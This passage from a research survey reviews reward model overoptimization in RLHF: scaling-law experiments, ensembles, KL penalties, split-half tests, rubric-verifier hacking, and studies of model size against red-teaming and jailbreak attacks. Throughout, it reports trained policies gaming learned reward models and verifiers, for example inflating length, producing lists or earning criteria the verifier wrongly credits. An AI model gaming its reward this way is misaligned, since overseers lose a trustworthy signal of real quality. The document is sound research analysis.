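Reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that point, more data helped, and larger models generally improved faster, but they needed about as many comparisons as small ones to start improving.

Gao and colleagues checked whether the problem with the small datasets was too few training steps. They trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons four times over and on 8,000 comparisons once, which takes the same number of steps. Repeating the same comparisons lowered the loss much less than adding new ones. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought it to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 brought it to 0.655.

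The figure of 2,000 is not necessarily a general minimum. Gao and colleagues note that their finding of no advantage for larger models contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be specific to their setup. A year earlier, Anthropic had found that pretraining on web votes helped its larger reward models when the final stage had only 500 comparisons, so the threshold probably depends on what a model has already learned.

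### The curve on open models

The closest replication is *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which repeated the whole design with publicly available models and data. It used a 1.4B-parameter Pythia policy, proxy reward models of 7M, 44M and 1.3B parameters, and instructions from AlpacaFarm. Its gold model was AlpacaFarm's open 7B reward model, which was trained on human preferences.

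Coste and colleagues also saw the gold score rise and then fall, but with best-of-n the fall was hard to see until they deliberately mislabeled 25% of the proxy's training comparisons. They chose that rate because human labelers often disagree about that much. They think they needed the noise because they couldn't optimize hard enough to see a clear fall without it. They stopped at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, and generating and scoring that many answers for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours. With PPO, which moves a policy much further, overoptimization grew as training continued.

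This confirms the shape of the curve but doesn't test the formula, because Coste and colleagues compared their plots with OpenAI's by eye and fitted no coefficients. The positions of the PPO peaks can't be compared either, because the researchers estimated KL with an approximation that works best for small changes.

Gao and colleagues also suggested that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons should withstand optimization equally well, though they described their evidence as weak. Coste and colleagues' results complicate this suggestion. They trained five 44M-parameter proxy reward models on identical, correctly labeled data with different random seeds, and only the one with the highest loss did not overoptimize.

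A mathematical argument can support the shape without any formula. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) offer a theorem that under best-of-n sampling, average true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded measure of true quality, but it needs a further condition. For example, if the only good answers are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and those in the top 0.1%, best-of-n returns a good answer 61% of the time at n = 3, 7% at n = 30 and 95% at n = 3,000, so average quality changes direction twice. A second change is impossible if true quality rises up to some proxy score and falls beyond it, as it plausibly does when a reward model works well on ordinary answers and fails on extreme ones.

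Khalaf and colleagues also reused Coste and colleagues' generated answers and training setup, and saw the rise and fall again in runs with noisy labels. This is a useful but not independent check on the earlier result.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on OpenAI's Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same comparisons. They used seven strengths of the KL constraint to get policies at different distances from the starting model, then had GPT-4 compare the policies' summaries with the ones in the dataset.

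In most settings, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. When the constraint was weak, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of the data, so repeated training on the same examples does not fully explain the decline. IPO was less prone to the decline than the other two methods. Penalizing long answers did not remove it and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of their *best-of-n* curve, did about as well, so this experiment does not show which of the two laws fits better. Neither can be literally true of win rates, because both formulas eventually fall below 0%. They are best read as convenient descriptions of a rise and fall over the range that researchers have measured.

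Rafailov and colleagues suggest a cause that is specific to methods like DPO. The comparisons contain no information about answers that don't appear in them, and the loss doesn't stop the policy from favoring those answers. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, with one labeler preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B minimizes the DPO loss, but so does one that always gives C, which nobody has judged. The similar curves may therefore have different causes in DPO and PPO.

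### Why random errors are not enough

Picking the highest-scoring of many answers favors those that the reward model has overrated, much as the winner of an auction tends to be a bidder who overestimated the prize's value. This explains why true quality is lower than the score, but not why it would decline with further optimization.

Gao and colleagues show this with a simple model. Let the proxy score equal true quality plus independent noise, both with Gaussian distributions. Among answers whose score is s above average, true quality is above average by

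s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If true quality and the noise in the score have equal variance, half of every gain in the score is real. The real gain shrinks as the noise grows, but it never becomes a loss. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores well after extra length has stopped helping.

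A decline can also occur when the errors are concentrated in bad answers. Suppose the reward model scores 99% of answers perfectly, and their quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% all have a quality of −1, but their scores are random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Answers that score above 2 have an average quality of 2.2, because nearly all of them are scored accurately. Of the answers that score above 4, 88% are from the bad 1%, and the average quality is −0.4. All the distributions are Gaussian, so the decline doesn't require extreme errors.

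Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when extreme errors do occur in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They proved that if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that very high values are rare but not exponentially rare, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the starting model stays close to zero. If errors cause the heavy tail, such a policy may be no better than the starting model.

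A policy can raise its average score without improving its answers by occasionally producing one that the reward model vastly overrates. Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers raises its average score by about 1.5, even if its other 999 answers are unchanged. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.013 nats, so the KL penalty is tiny. However, if the errors have thin enough tails and are independent of true quality, loosening the penalty keeps improving the answers.

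Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice on two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other the 7B Starling. The models' scores looked light-tailed on most samples, although Starling's scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. A search for text that Starling would overrate also found nothing dangerous. A language model that produced the best result 1% of the time would have diverged from the original by about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so a more powerful method might find worse cases.

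Overoptimization happens even though these reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that errors and quality are not independent, as in the example with the bad 1%. They also say OpenAI's closed reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Nobody has settled the cause, which is less well established than the curve itself.

### Combining several reward models

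If overoptimization exploits one reward model's mistakes, a group of models that make different mistakes should be harder to exploit. Coste and colleagues trained five copies of a reward model on the same data with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking either the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the scores' variance.

For best-of-n, taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing disagreement removed the decline, while the plain average still declined when the labels were noisy. Final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were correct, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of them were wrong. These percentages are hard to interpret because the reward's zero point is arbitrary. The advantage looks more modest when answers are compared prompt by prompt. With 44M reward models and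 noisy labels, the ensembles' choices beat a single model's on about 58% of prompts.

With PPO, the two cautious methods only reduced the decline. Adding a small KL penalty stopped the decline, and the gold score stayed near its best level even when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained T5 language models from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to 3B parameters, and fine-tuned each one into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from the same pretraining run with ensembles whose members came from different runs. The reward models learned from human comparisons on two of the three tasks, Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. On the third, they rewarded news summaries for being consistent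 with the article.

All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on held-out data, but they disagreed once a policy had been optimized against one of them. Two models with different pretraining ranked different answers first out of the same 16 more than half the time. Models with shared pretraining agreed more, including about answers that models with different pretraining rated poorly. Ensembles therefore worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In a test with 3B reward models on Reddit summaries, judged by a larger T5 reward model, best-of-n beat the fine-tuned policy 85% of the time with a single reward model, 87% with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 90% with one pretrained separately.

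Under PPO, the larger model's scores sometimes fell even as the training objective improved. This happened most with single reward models, and with separately pretrained ensembles only at the smallest size. But Eisenstein and colleagues also found habits that no ensemble prevented, because every member rewarded them:

| Task | What happened during training against the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness dialogues | About half the answers became lists, compared with 8% of answers in the human data |
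| Reddit summaries | Length doubled, and so did the longest stretch of text shared with the post |
| Factual news summaries | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers |

Coste and colleagues' design could easily miss problems of this kind. All five of their reward models started from the same pretrained network, and randomly mislabeling data creates errors that tend to cancel out, the kind an ensemble handles best.

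A theoretical result is consistent with Google's experiments. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained on its average score approaches the policy that would come from averaging all possible members. The gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members. The policy it approaches is ideal if the members' errors average out to zero, but if the members share a bias, a larger ensemble reproduces that bias more faithfully.

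Changing the shape of the reward can also help. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) replaced the score r with log σ(r − r₀), where σ is the logistic function and r₀ is the score of a reference answer that is already good. The new reward rises almost in step with r below r₀ and flattens above it. If two answers would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, the ideal policy with a KL penalty coefficient of 1 multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by 10 under the raw score, but by only 1.01 under the transformed score. On Anthropic's dialogues, policies trained on raw scores got worse at high KL, and the transformation reduced the damage.

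### Gold models and human judgment

A gold model is also an imperfect judge. In the riddle above, the right answer is a sponge, but OpenAI's gold model scored the pothole slightly higher. Coste and colleagues published sample answers to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was "a major hub" for airlines, a clear case of overoptimization. The ensemble that penalized disagreement produced a more readable answer, but a person who knew the area would mark it down too, because it put the airport about 70 miles east of the city when it is about 14 miles south.

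Gold models may understate the problem. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models can share errors, and a gold model can't reveal a mistake it shares with the proxy. Eisenstein and colleagues found some evidence of this. They judged their policies with both the larger T5 model, which was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, and Google's PaLM 2, which was not. The decline under PPO was larger when PaLM 2 was the judge. OpenAI's error-free labels probably also made its proxies more robust than human labels would have.

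However, the smallest proxies in these experiments were far weaker than the reward models companies used in products. A policy has much more to exploit in a 3M-parameter proxy than in InstructGPT's 6B reward model. The distance at which gold reward peaked in 2022 is therefore a poor guide to where human ratings would peak for a particular product.

Some evidence suggests that people also find answers worse after too much optimization, although the details of the curve rest on model judges. Coste and colleagues cite signs of this decline in three earlier projects that used human feedback, by Ziegler, Stiennon, Dubois and their colleagues. Gao and colleagues likewise describe the effect as often observed but seldom measured carefully. In the two failed Pythia runs on Reddit summaries, total reward rose as the text deteriorated, and the deterioration was clear without a sophisticated judge.

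People sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their experiments could not capture this kind of failure even if the gold model imitated human labelers perfectly, because they use that model's score as the definition of quality.

### What the KL penalty adds

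The usual defense against overoptimization is the KL penalty. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a coefficient of only 0.001 and suspected the penalty was unnecessary. Gao and colleagues tested the penalty directly, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2B parameters each.

With a stronger penalty, the policy settled closer to its starting point. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues concluded that the penalty acts like early stopping.

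They caution that the result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and mention having seen some evidence that it is. They also note that PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which slows the growth of KL even when the explicit penalty is zero. The experiment therefore compares PPO with and without an added KL penalty, and doesn't show that a policy can be trained without any restraint.

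Coste and colleagues found that the KL penalty could prevent the decline. With a single 44M reward model and noisy labels, they needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the final gold score was much lower than the best they could reach by other means. With an ensemble that took the lowest score or penalized disagreement, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the gold score.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's. A penalty that works like early stopping can always prevent a decline by halting the policy before the peak, but the policy then misses some of the improvement. Coste and colleagues did not set out to test whether the gold score depends only on distance, so that claim still rests mainly on one closed experiment. The coefficients are also hard to compare between papers. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing the coefficient by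 ten, so the difference between 0.2 in one project and 0.001 in another may be smaller or larger than it seems.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues worked out how the penalty and the reward model's errors interact. The ideal policy from the previous section weights each answer by e^(r/λ), where λ is the penalty coefficient. If the reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, the error alone multiplies that answer's weight by e^(1/λ), which is about 7 when λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 when λ = 0.1. A weaker penalty exponentially magnifies both the errors and the useful part of the reward. So no coefficient is safe for every reward model, and a more accurate reward model can work with a weaker penalty.

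Kwa and colleagues' theorem shows that the KL penalty offers no guarantee when errors are heavy-tailed, since a policy can then exploit them with almost no increase in KL divergence. They conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. They prove that such policies exist but think ordinary training is unlikely to find the most extreme ones. A reward with an upper limit, like the transformed one above, rules them out.

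Researchers still use the penalty when the reward is a learned score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, for example, kept it in their 2026 runs with PPO and GRPO. The case for it is weaker when a program checks the answers, as in much recent training on mathematics and code. A program that compares a final result with the correct one is as reliable for an unusual answer as for a familiar one, so answers don't need to stay close to a reward model's training data. With either kind of reward, the penalty is also meant to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer. Every overoptimization curve described here comes from learned preferences, so none shows how much KL divergence is safe when answers can be checked.

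## Whether larger models are more robust

People often say that larger models are more robust, but the early papers make three separate claims about size:

- Larger reward models are harder for a policy to exploit.
- Larger policies do not exploit a reward model more than smaller ones do.
- Larger models trained with RLHF are harder for people to provoke into harmful answers.

Later work supports the claim about reward models, but mainly for models from the same family trained on the same data. The claim about policies came from comparing only two sizes, and newer evidence is mixed. The claim about harmful answers has the narrowest support, because it depended on how Anthropic measured harm and because size doesn't predict safety well across model families.

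### The split-half test

Researchers need a second way to score a policy's answers to see whether it is exploiting its reward model. Bai and colleagues used something like a held-out test set, which avoided collecting human comparisons throughout a run. They split their static dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimized a policy against one (the train model) and scored its answers with the other (the test model). Both scores should rise if the policy is learning to write better answers, but only the train model's score should rise if the policy is exploiting that model's quirks.

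They did this for all seven policy sizes, once with a 52B train model for every policy and once with a train model the same size as the policy. Test models of all seven sizes then scored each policy. The train and test models' scores always agreed early in training and later diverged, with the test model giving the lower score. Training looked robust up to about 150,000 samples. The policies could write at most 32 tokens per answer, so this figure may not apply to longer answers.

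The test can miss a lot of exploitation. Suppose the two scores for an answer are

r_train = q + c + e₁

r_test = q + c + e₂

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that both reward models make, and e₁ and e₂ are errors that only one of them makes. A policy can raise r_train by increasing any of q, c and e₁. The gap between the scores reveals growth in e₁ but not in c. Bai and colleagues therefore call the experiments "not conclusive". The shared errors could be large, because the same workers had labeled both halves and 52B models had written nearly all the answers. Google's later experiments with ensembles found habits that every reward model in a group rewarded.

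The test's evidence about size is weaker than its evidence of overfitting. Bai and colleagues compared the scores of all seven policies after 200,000 samples and found that larger test models gave the policies scores that were further apart. They concluded that larger reward models are more robust. But a more confident reward model also gives scores that are further apart. If a small model predicts a 60% chance that people will prefer one answer and a large model predicts 75%, their score differences are 0.4 and 1.1, and neither figure measures exploitation.

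In a more relevant comparison from the paper, policies trained against small reward models eventually did badly when a 52B model judged them, while policies trained against a 52B model did not. This is consistent with policies exploiting weak reward models. But a 52B judge may share more errors with a 52B reward model than with a small one, which would exaggerate the difference.

### Larger reward models in later experiments

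Gao and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because the same gold model judged every policy. When they varied only the proxy reward model's size, the coefficients of their overoptimization formulas changed smoothly, roughly logarithmically with that size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy, while β, which governs the decline, fell as the proxy grew. With α fixed, the formula gives the same gold reward for every proxy at a KL of 1 nat. Beyond that point, larger proxies yield more gold reward, with a higher peak at a larger KL.

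Gao and colleagues left out two proxies with fewer than 3M parameters because they were barely more accurate than chance and did not fit the trend. Every proxy was smaller than the 6B gold model that labeled its data. Part of the trend may therefore show how well a small GPT-3 model can imitate a larger one, which could be easier than imitating people.

The creative-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues extend the range on open Qwen3 models. With judges that answered without reasoning first, the 4B policy's peak Elo rating rose from 1488 with a 4B judge to 1549 with an 8B judge and 1719 with a 14B judge. At these ratings, the policy trained with the 14B judge would win 79% of comparisons against the one trained with the 4B judge. These ratings come from a larger pool of policies than the earlier Elo figures, so the two sets are not comparable. The trend was less regular with reasoning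 judges, where the 8B judge slightly outperformed the 14B one.

The gold judge was also a Qwen3 model, and a high rating from it did not rule out exploitation. At its peak, the 4B policy trained with the 4B non-reasoning judge began 94% of its stories with the same line.

The gains were smaller on tests whose questions have correct answers. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9B GLM-4 policy against 9B and 32B reward models trained on the same data. The table shows scores after PPO with four sampled answers per prompt.

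| Test | Before RLHF | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| Average | 50.7 | 52.3 | 53.5 |

Using the 32B reward model instead of the 9B one raised the average score by 1.2 points, but by only 0.6 when the policy sampled 16 answers per prompt. On AlignBench, a test of open-ended chat, training with the 9B model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suspect the 32B model overfitted to noise in the preference data. They measured how useful each reward model was rather than how far the policy exploited it, although they saw rewards keep rising after most test scores had leveled off.

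*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured exploitation directly. The researchers rewarded policies for meeting written criteria, such as whether a medical answer mentions a particular warning. An AI verifier decided which criteria an answer met. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that three stronger AI judges all rejected.

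With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Using the stronger GPT-OSS-120B reduced exploitation but did not end it, and the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

Larger verifiers were not always better. On medical criteria, Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed with the majority of the three judges 62% of the time, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B agreed 90% of the time. The claim that larger reward models are harder to exploit should therefore be limited to models that differ only in size, where it is well supported. A small, well-trained judge can easily be better than a larger one from another family.

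### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared 1.2B and 6B policies and found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. This surprised them, because they had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy did start with better answers and gain less. The result was similar whether the reward model had 12M or 3B parameters.

The larger policy also moved away from its starting point more slowly, with a lower KL divergence from the initial policy than the smaller one had after the same number of training steps. One explanation Gao and colleagues offer is that a larger policy is better at modeling the human demonstrations it starts from, so it begins at a higher level but is no more able to exploit the reward model.

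The paper lists its use of only two model sizes as a limitation, but other researchers have since relied on the result. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites it to support its choice of policy.

The finding that larger policies improve less has held up at much larger sizes. Hou and colleagues trained policies of 9B to 200B parameters with a fixed 32B reward model. The average gain on mathematics, programming and science questions fell from 4.4 points for the 9B policy to 1.9 for the 200B one. Gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200B parameters, so the smaller reward model's size alone does not explain the trend. Larger policies also begin with higher test scores, which leaves less room for improvement. The experiment had no gold judge, so it could not test whether larger policies exploit the reward model more.

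Two 2026 experiments relevant to exploitation had differing results. Mahmoud and colleagues first did their medical run with the weak verifier on a 7B-parameter policy, then repeated it on 14B and 32B policies. At all three sizes, the share of newly credited criteria that the stronger judges rejected began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. This agrees with OpenAI's result, which came from a different task and a very different kind of reward.

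Raychev and colleagues trained policies of 0.6B to 8B parameters against a fixed 4B judge. When the judge answered without reasoning, larger policies simply scored higher. When it reasoned first, the 8B policy reached the highest peak but began to decline much sooner:

| Policy size | When gold rating peaked (about 460 steps recorded) |
|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Near the end |
| 4B | Around step 320 |
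| 8B | Around step 130 |

This doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's result, because Gao and colleagues located the peaks by KL, while Raychev and colleagues used training steps. If the 8B policy moved further with each step, it could have peaked after fewer steps but at a similar KL. The surviving KL records are too heavily processed to check this. An early decline still matters to someone deciding when to stop a run, whatever the KL.

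It is still unsettled whether larger policies exploit a reward model more. No one appears to have compared peak KL at more than two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn against extending their curves to much more capable models. Their own models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they thought the scaling laws might break down for models that could.

### Why Anthropic's small policies were unstable

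In Anthropic's runs, smaller policies seemed less robust than larger ones because they were harder to keep stable. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the reward models' training data, which came almost entirely from 52B-parameter models. If they are right, the instability came from a mismatch between policy and reward model rather than from a weakness of small policies.

Later results make the explanation plausible. One is the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar answers described earlier. Razin and colleagues also found that different policies learn best from different reward models, so a reward model that suits a 52B policy may be a poor choice for a 13M one.

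Another possible explanation is that Anthropic skipped supervised fine-tuning. In Havrilla and colleagues' open experiments, small policies needed that stage before PPO could raise their reward. The two explanations overlap, because fine-tuning a small model on a 52B model's replies also makes its answers more like those the reward model was trained on. But fine-tuning doesn't always prevent instability, as the two failed 1B Pythia runs showed.

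To separate these causes, someone would need to collect comparisons of a small policy's own answers, train a reward model on them, and see whether the instability disappears. Nobody seems to have done this, so the explanation is untested.

### Provoking harmful answers

Robustness can also mean resisting people who try to get harmful answers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 US crowdworkers to provoke Anthropic's models and collected 38,961 attempts. The models had 2.7B, 13B or 52B parameters and came in four versions: a plain language model, one with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, one that used rejection sampling, and one trained with RLHF. The workers did not know which they were talking to. According to the abstract, larger RLHF models were harder to provoke, while the other versions showed no trend with size.

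That conclusion depends on the measure used. The workers rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation, and these ratings showed no clear trend with model size for any version. The trend appeared only in scores from a reward model trained to recognize harmless replies, with each conversation scored by its worst reply.

This measure favors RLHF models, because Anthropic trained them to score highly on the same kind of reward model. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that good scores were therefore expected. The split-half test had shown that such scores become inflated as training continues. Policy size was also confounded with reward model size, since a 2.7B policy learned from a 2.7B reward model and a 52B policy from a 52B one. The larger policies may have been safer because they had better reward models.

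When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement among them and the worker who first rated each one was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. But each size of RLHF model faced more than 2,200 attempts, so random disagreement alone is unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

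A good harmlessness score also doesn't mean that a model handles difficult requests well. The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to provoke into harmful responses at every size, but Ganguli and colleagues thought this was often because they were evasive.

### Later tests of size and resistance

The closest thing to a systematic follow-up is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), who point out that three sizes are too few to establish a trend. They tested Pythia models from 7.6M to 11.6B parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B, using automated attacks instead of human attackers. Most of the models were classifiers fine-tuned for tasks such as spotting spam, with no safety training, and an attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

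Among these classifiers, larger models were often but not always more robust. On movie reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7B parameters was easier to fool than one with 124M. On a task comparing word lengths, size made no difference.

The trend was much clearer in the safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5, which the researchers tested on harmful requests. They counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack, so that small models would not look worse just because they refused less often to begin with. By this measure, resistance to the attack rose steadily with model size.

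Howe and colleagues think safety training explains the difference. In a separate experiment, they trained classifiers on examples of attacks. Larger classifiers needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness. This fits Anthropic's finding that size helped only the RLHF models, but it doesn't show that RLHF was responsible. Qwen2.5 went through several stages of training after pretraining, and its developers have not described them all in detail.

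Comparisons across model families show little benefit from size. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation (0.11) between a small model's size and the average success rate of attacks. A positive correlation means that larger models are more vulnerable. For two of the attacks, which used meaningful text, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.50. The paper suggests that larger models were more vulnerable to these because they understood the instructions better.

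*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation in the other direction, −0.64, among seven models. With so few models, the correlation would have to be about −0.79 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The individual results show how much else matters:

| Model | Size | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8B | 17.2% |
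| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 30.8% |
| Mistral | 7B | 62.0% |

Attacks succeeded more than three times as often against Mistral as against Llama 3, although the two models are almost the same size. The way a model is trained can evidently affect its robustness far more than a modest difference in size.

Anthropic's claim therefore holds only within one model family with similar safety training, where larger models can be harder to provoke. The best open evidence for this comes from automated attacks on a single model family. No later study described here repeated the original test, in which people tried to provoke RLHF models of different sizes, and their own reports showed no clear trend with model size.

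## Whether fresh data from the current model helps

A reward model learns from one set of answers, but training then moves the policy toward answers unlike them. To address this, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed collecting new comparisons from the latest policy, retraining the reward model on old and new data together, training a new policy, and repeating the process. They reported that this produced better policies than a fixed dataset, even with the same number of comparisons.

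No open project described here has repeated that experiment with new human labels. Open experiments show that a policy usually learns more from its own recent answers than from a fixed dataset, even when a fixed reward model labels those answers. They also show that PPO isn't essential. It often does somewhat better than DPO, but better preference data can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

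### Anthropic's test

Bai and colleagues thought their reward models became unreliable at high scores because the training data contained few very good answers. A policy trained to score highly writes such answers, so collecting comparisons of its answers should provide the missing data. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers less varied, so Anthropic had its crowdworkers work with several versions of the policy at once.

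The final reward model agreed with the workers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the original context-distilled models, 70% of those from rejection sampling and 67% of those from the RLHF models. Some decline is expected, since reward models are less accurate when both answers are good, partly because the scores are then closer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 74% accuracy corresponds to a score difference of 1.05 and 67% to 0.71, so even a perfectly calibrated reward model would lose this much accuracy if the typical difference shrank by a third. The accuracies show that the new comparisons were harder, but they don't show whether training on them helped.

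Crowdworkers preferred the online policies to those trained on the static dataset, but the online policies had about 20% more data and better training settings. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled test with two 52B policies, trained only for helpfulness with identical settings. One policy's reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons from the base batch, and the other's on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the base, rejection-sampling and online batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

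This rules out dataset size and training settings as explanations, but others remain. Only a third of the mixture came from RLHF models, so the test can't separate their effect from the effect of rejection sampling. The prompts for reinforcement learning came partly from the comparisons, so they also differed between the runs. Bai and colleagues also think the quality of their workers probably improved over the project, which would have made the later labels better. In a cleaner test, the same workers would compare answers from old and new models to the same prompts during the same weeks.

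Fresh data did not make the reward model's scores fully trustworthy, either. Workers' ratings of the online policies still failed to match its predictions.

### What "online" means

Researchers use "online" for new human labels on the latest model's answers, for new answers that a fixed reward model scores, and for retraining in rounds. Methods combine these in different ways:

| Method | Source of the answers | Source of the labels |
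|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | A fixed dataset | The same dataset |
| PPO | The current policy, throughout training | A fixed reward model |
| Iterative DPO | The current policy, once per round | Usually a fixed reward model |
| Anthropic's online training | The current policy, throughout training | A reward model retrained on new human labels about once a week |

Anthropic's controlled test used PPO to train both policies, so each learned from its own fresh answers. The policies differed in the human comparisons used to train their reward models. Most open experiments hold those comparisons fixed and vary the source of the answers used to train the policy.

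### Fresh answers with a fixed reward model

It isn't obvious that new answers help without new labels, because a reward model trained on the same comparisons as an offline policy has no extra information about what people prefer.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether fresh data helps. They relabeled four open datasets with an 11B-parameter gold model, then trained one group of 770M-parameter policies directly on those labels. A second group of the same size wrote new answers throughout training, and a 770M preference model trained on the same labels ranked them. Both groups used the same loss function, IPO, so only the source of the answers differed.

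The online policies peaked higher on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Their advantage was larger on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues than on Chatbot Arena votes and Anthropic's harmlessness data. The researchers tried more settings for the offline policies than for the online ones, so the offline policies probably didn't do worse for lack of tuning.

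They then tested several explanations. One was that online training covers a wider range of answers. They saved every pair of answers from an online run and trained an offline policy on the same pairs in random order. On most of the datasets this policy did little better than an ordinary offline policy, though on Chatbot Arena it came close to the online result. Shuffling the pairs only lightly did no harm, which suggests that an answer is most useful while the policy is still likely to give it.

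Offline training improved the starting model only slightly even when it used better answers, with both answers in each pair coming from a fully trained online policy. Pairs worked better if at least one answer came from the starting model.

This may be because these losses reward a policy for making the preferred answer more likely *relative to* the rejected one. Suppose each answer starts with a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The loss improves because the preferred answer is now five times as likely as the other, but the policy gives it half as often as before. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the preferred answers in the dataset fell during training, most sharply for offline policies. Offline policies were also better than online ones at identifying the preferred answer in the dataset, yet they wrote worse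 answers. An online policy gets feedback on the answers it is likely to give.

The timing of the data mattered less with a simpler loss that only imitates the better answer in each pair, and shuffled online data then worked about as well as online training. The gap between online and offline training was smaller with 3B and 11B policies but did not disappear. A model judged all these results, and the policies were from the older T5 family, so the gap may be a different size with current models.

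*Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, found a similar benefit in a practical setting. DPO gave better average results when some of the answers came from the model about to be trained than when all came from other models. A small amount was enough, as the one set specifically labeled as on-policy supplied 19,444 of the 271,409 comparisons in the final 8B mixture.

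### Retraining in rounds

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published an open recipe for iterative DPO in *RLHF Workflow*. They started from an 8B Llama 3 model they had fine-tuned themselves and ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. In each round, they generated several answers to each prompt with the current policy and paired the answers that a fixed reward model scored highest and lowest. They then trained the policy on the comparisons collected so far.

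| Automated chat test | After SFT | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO |
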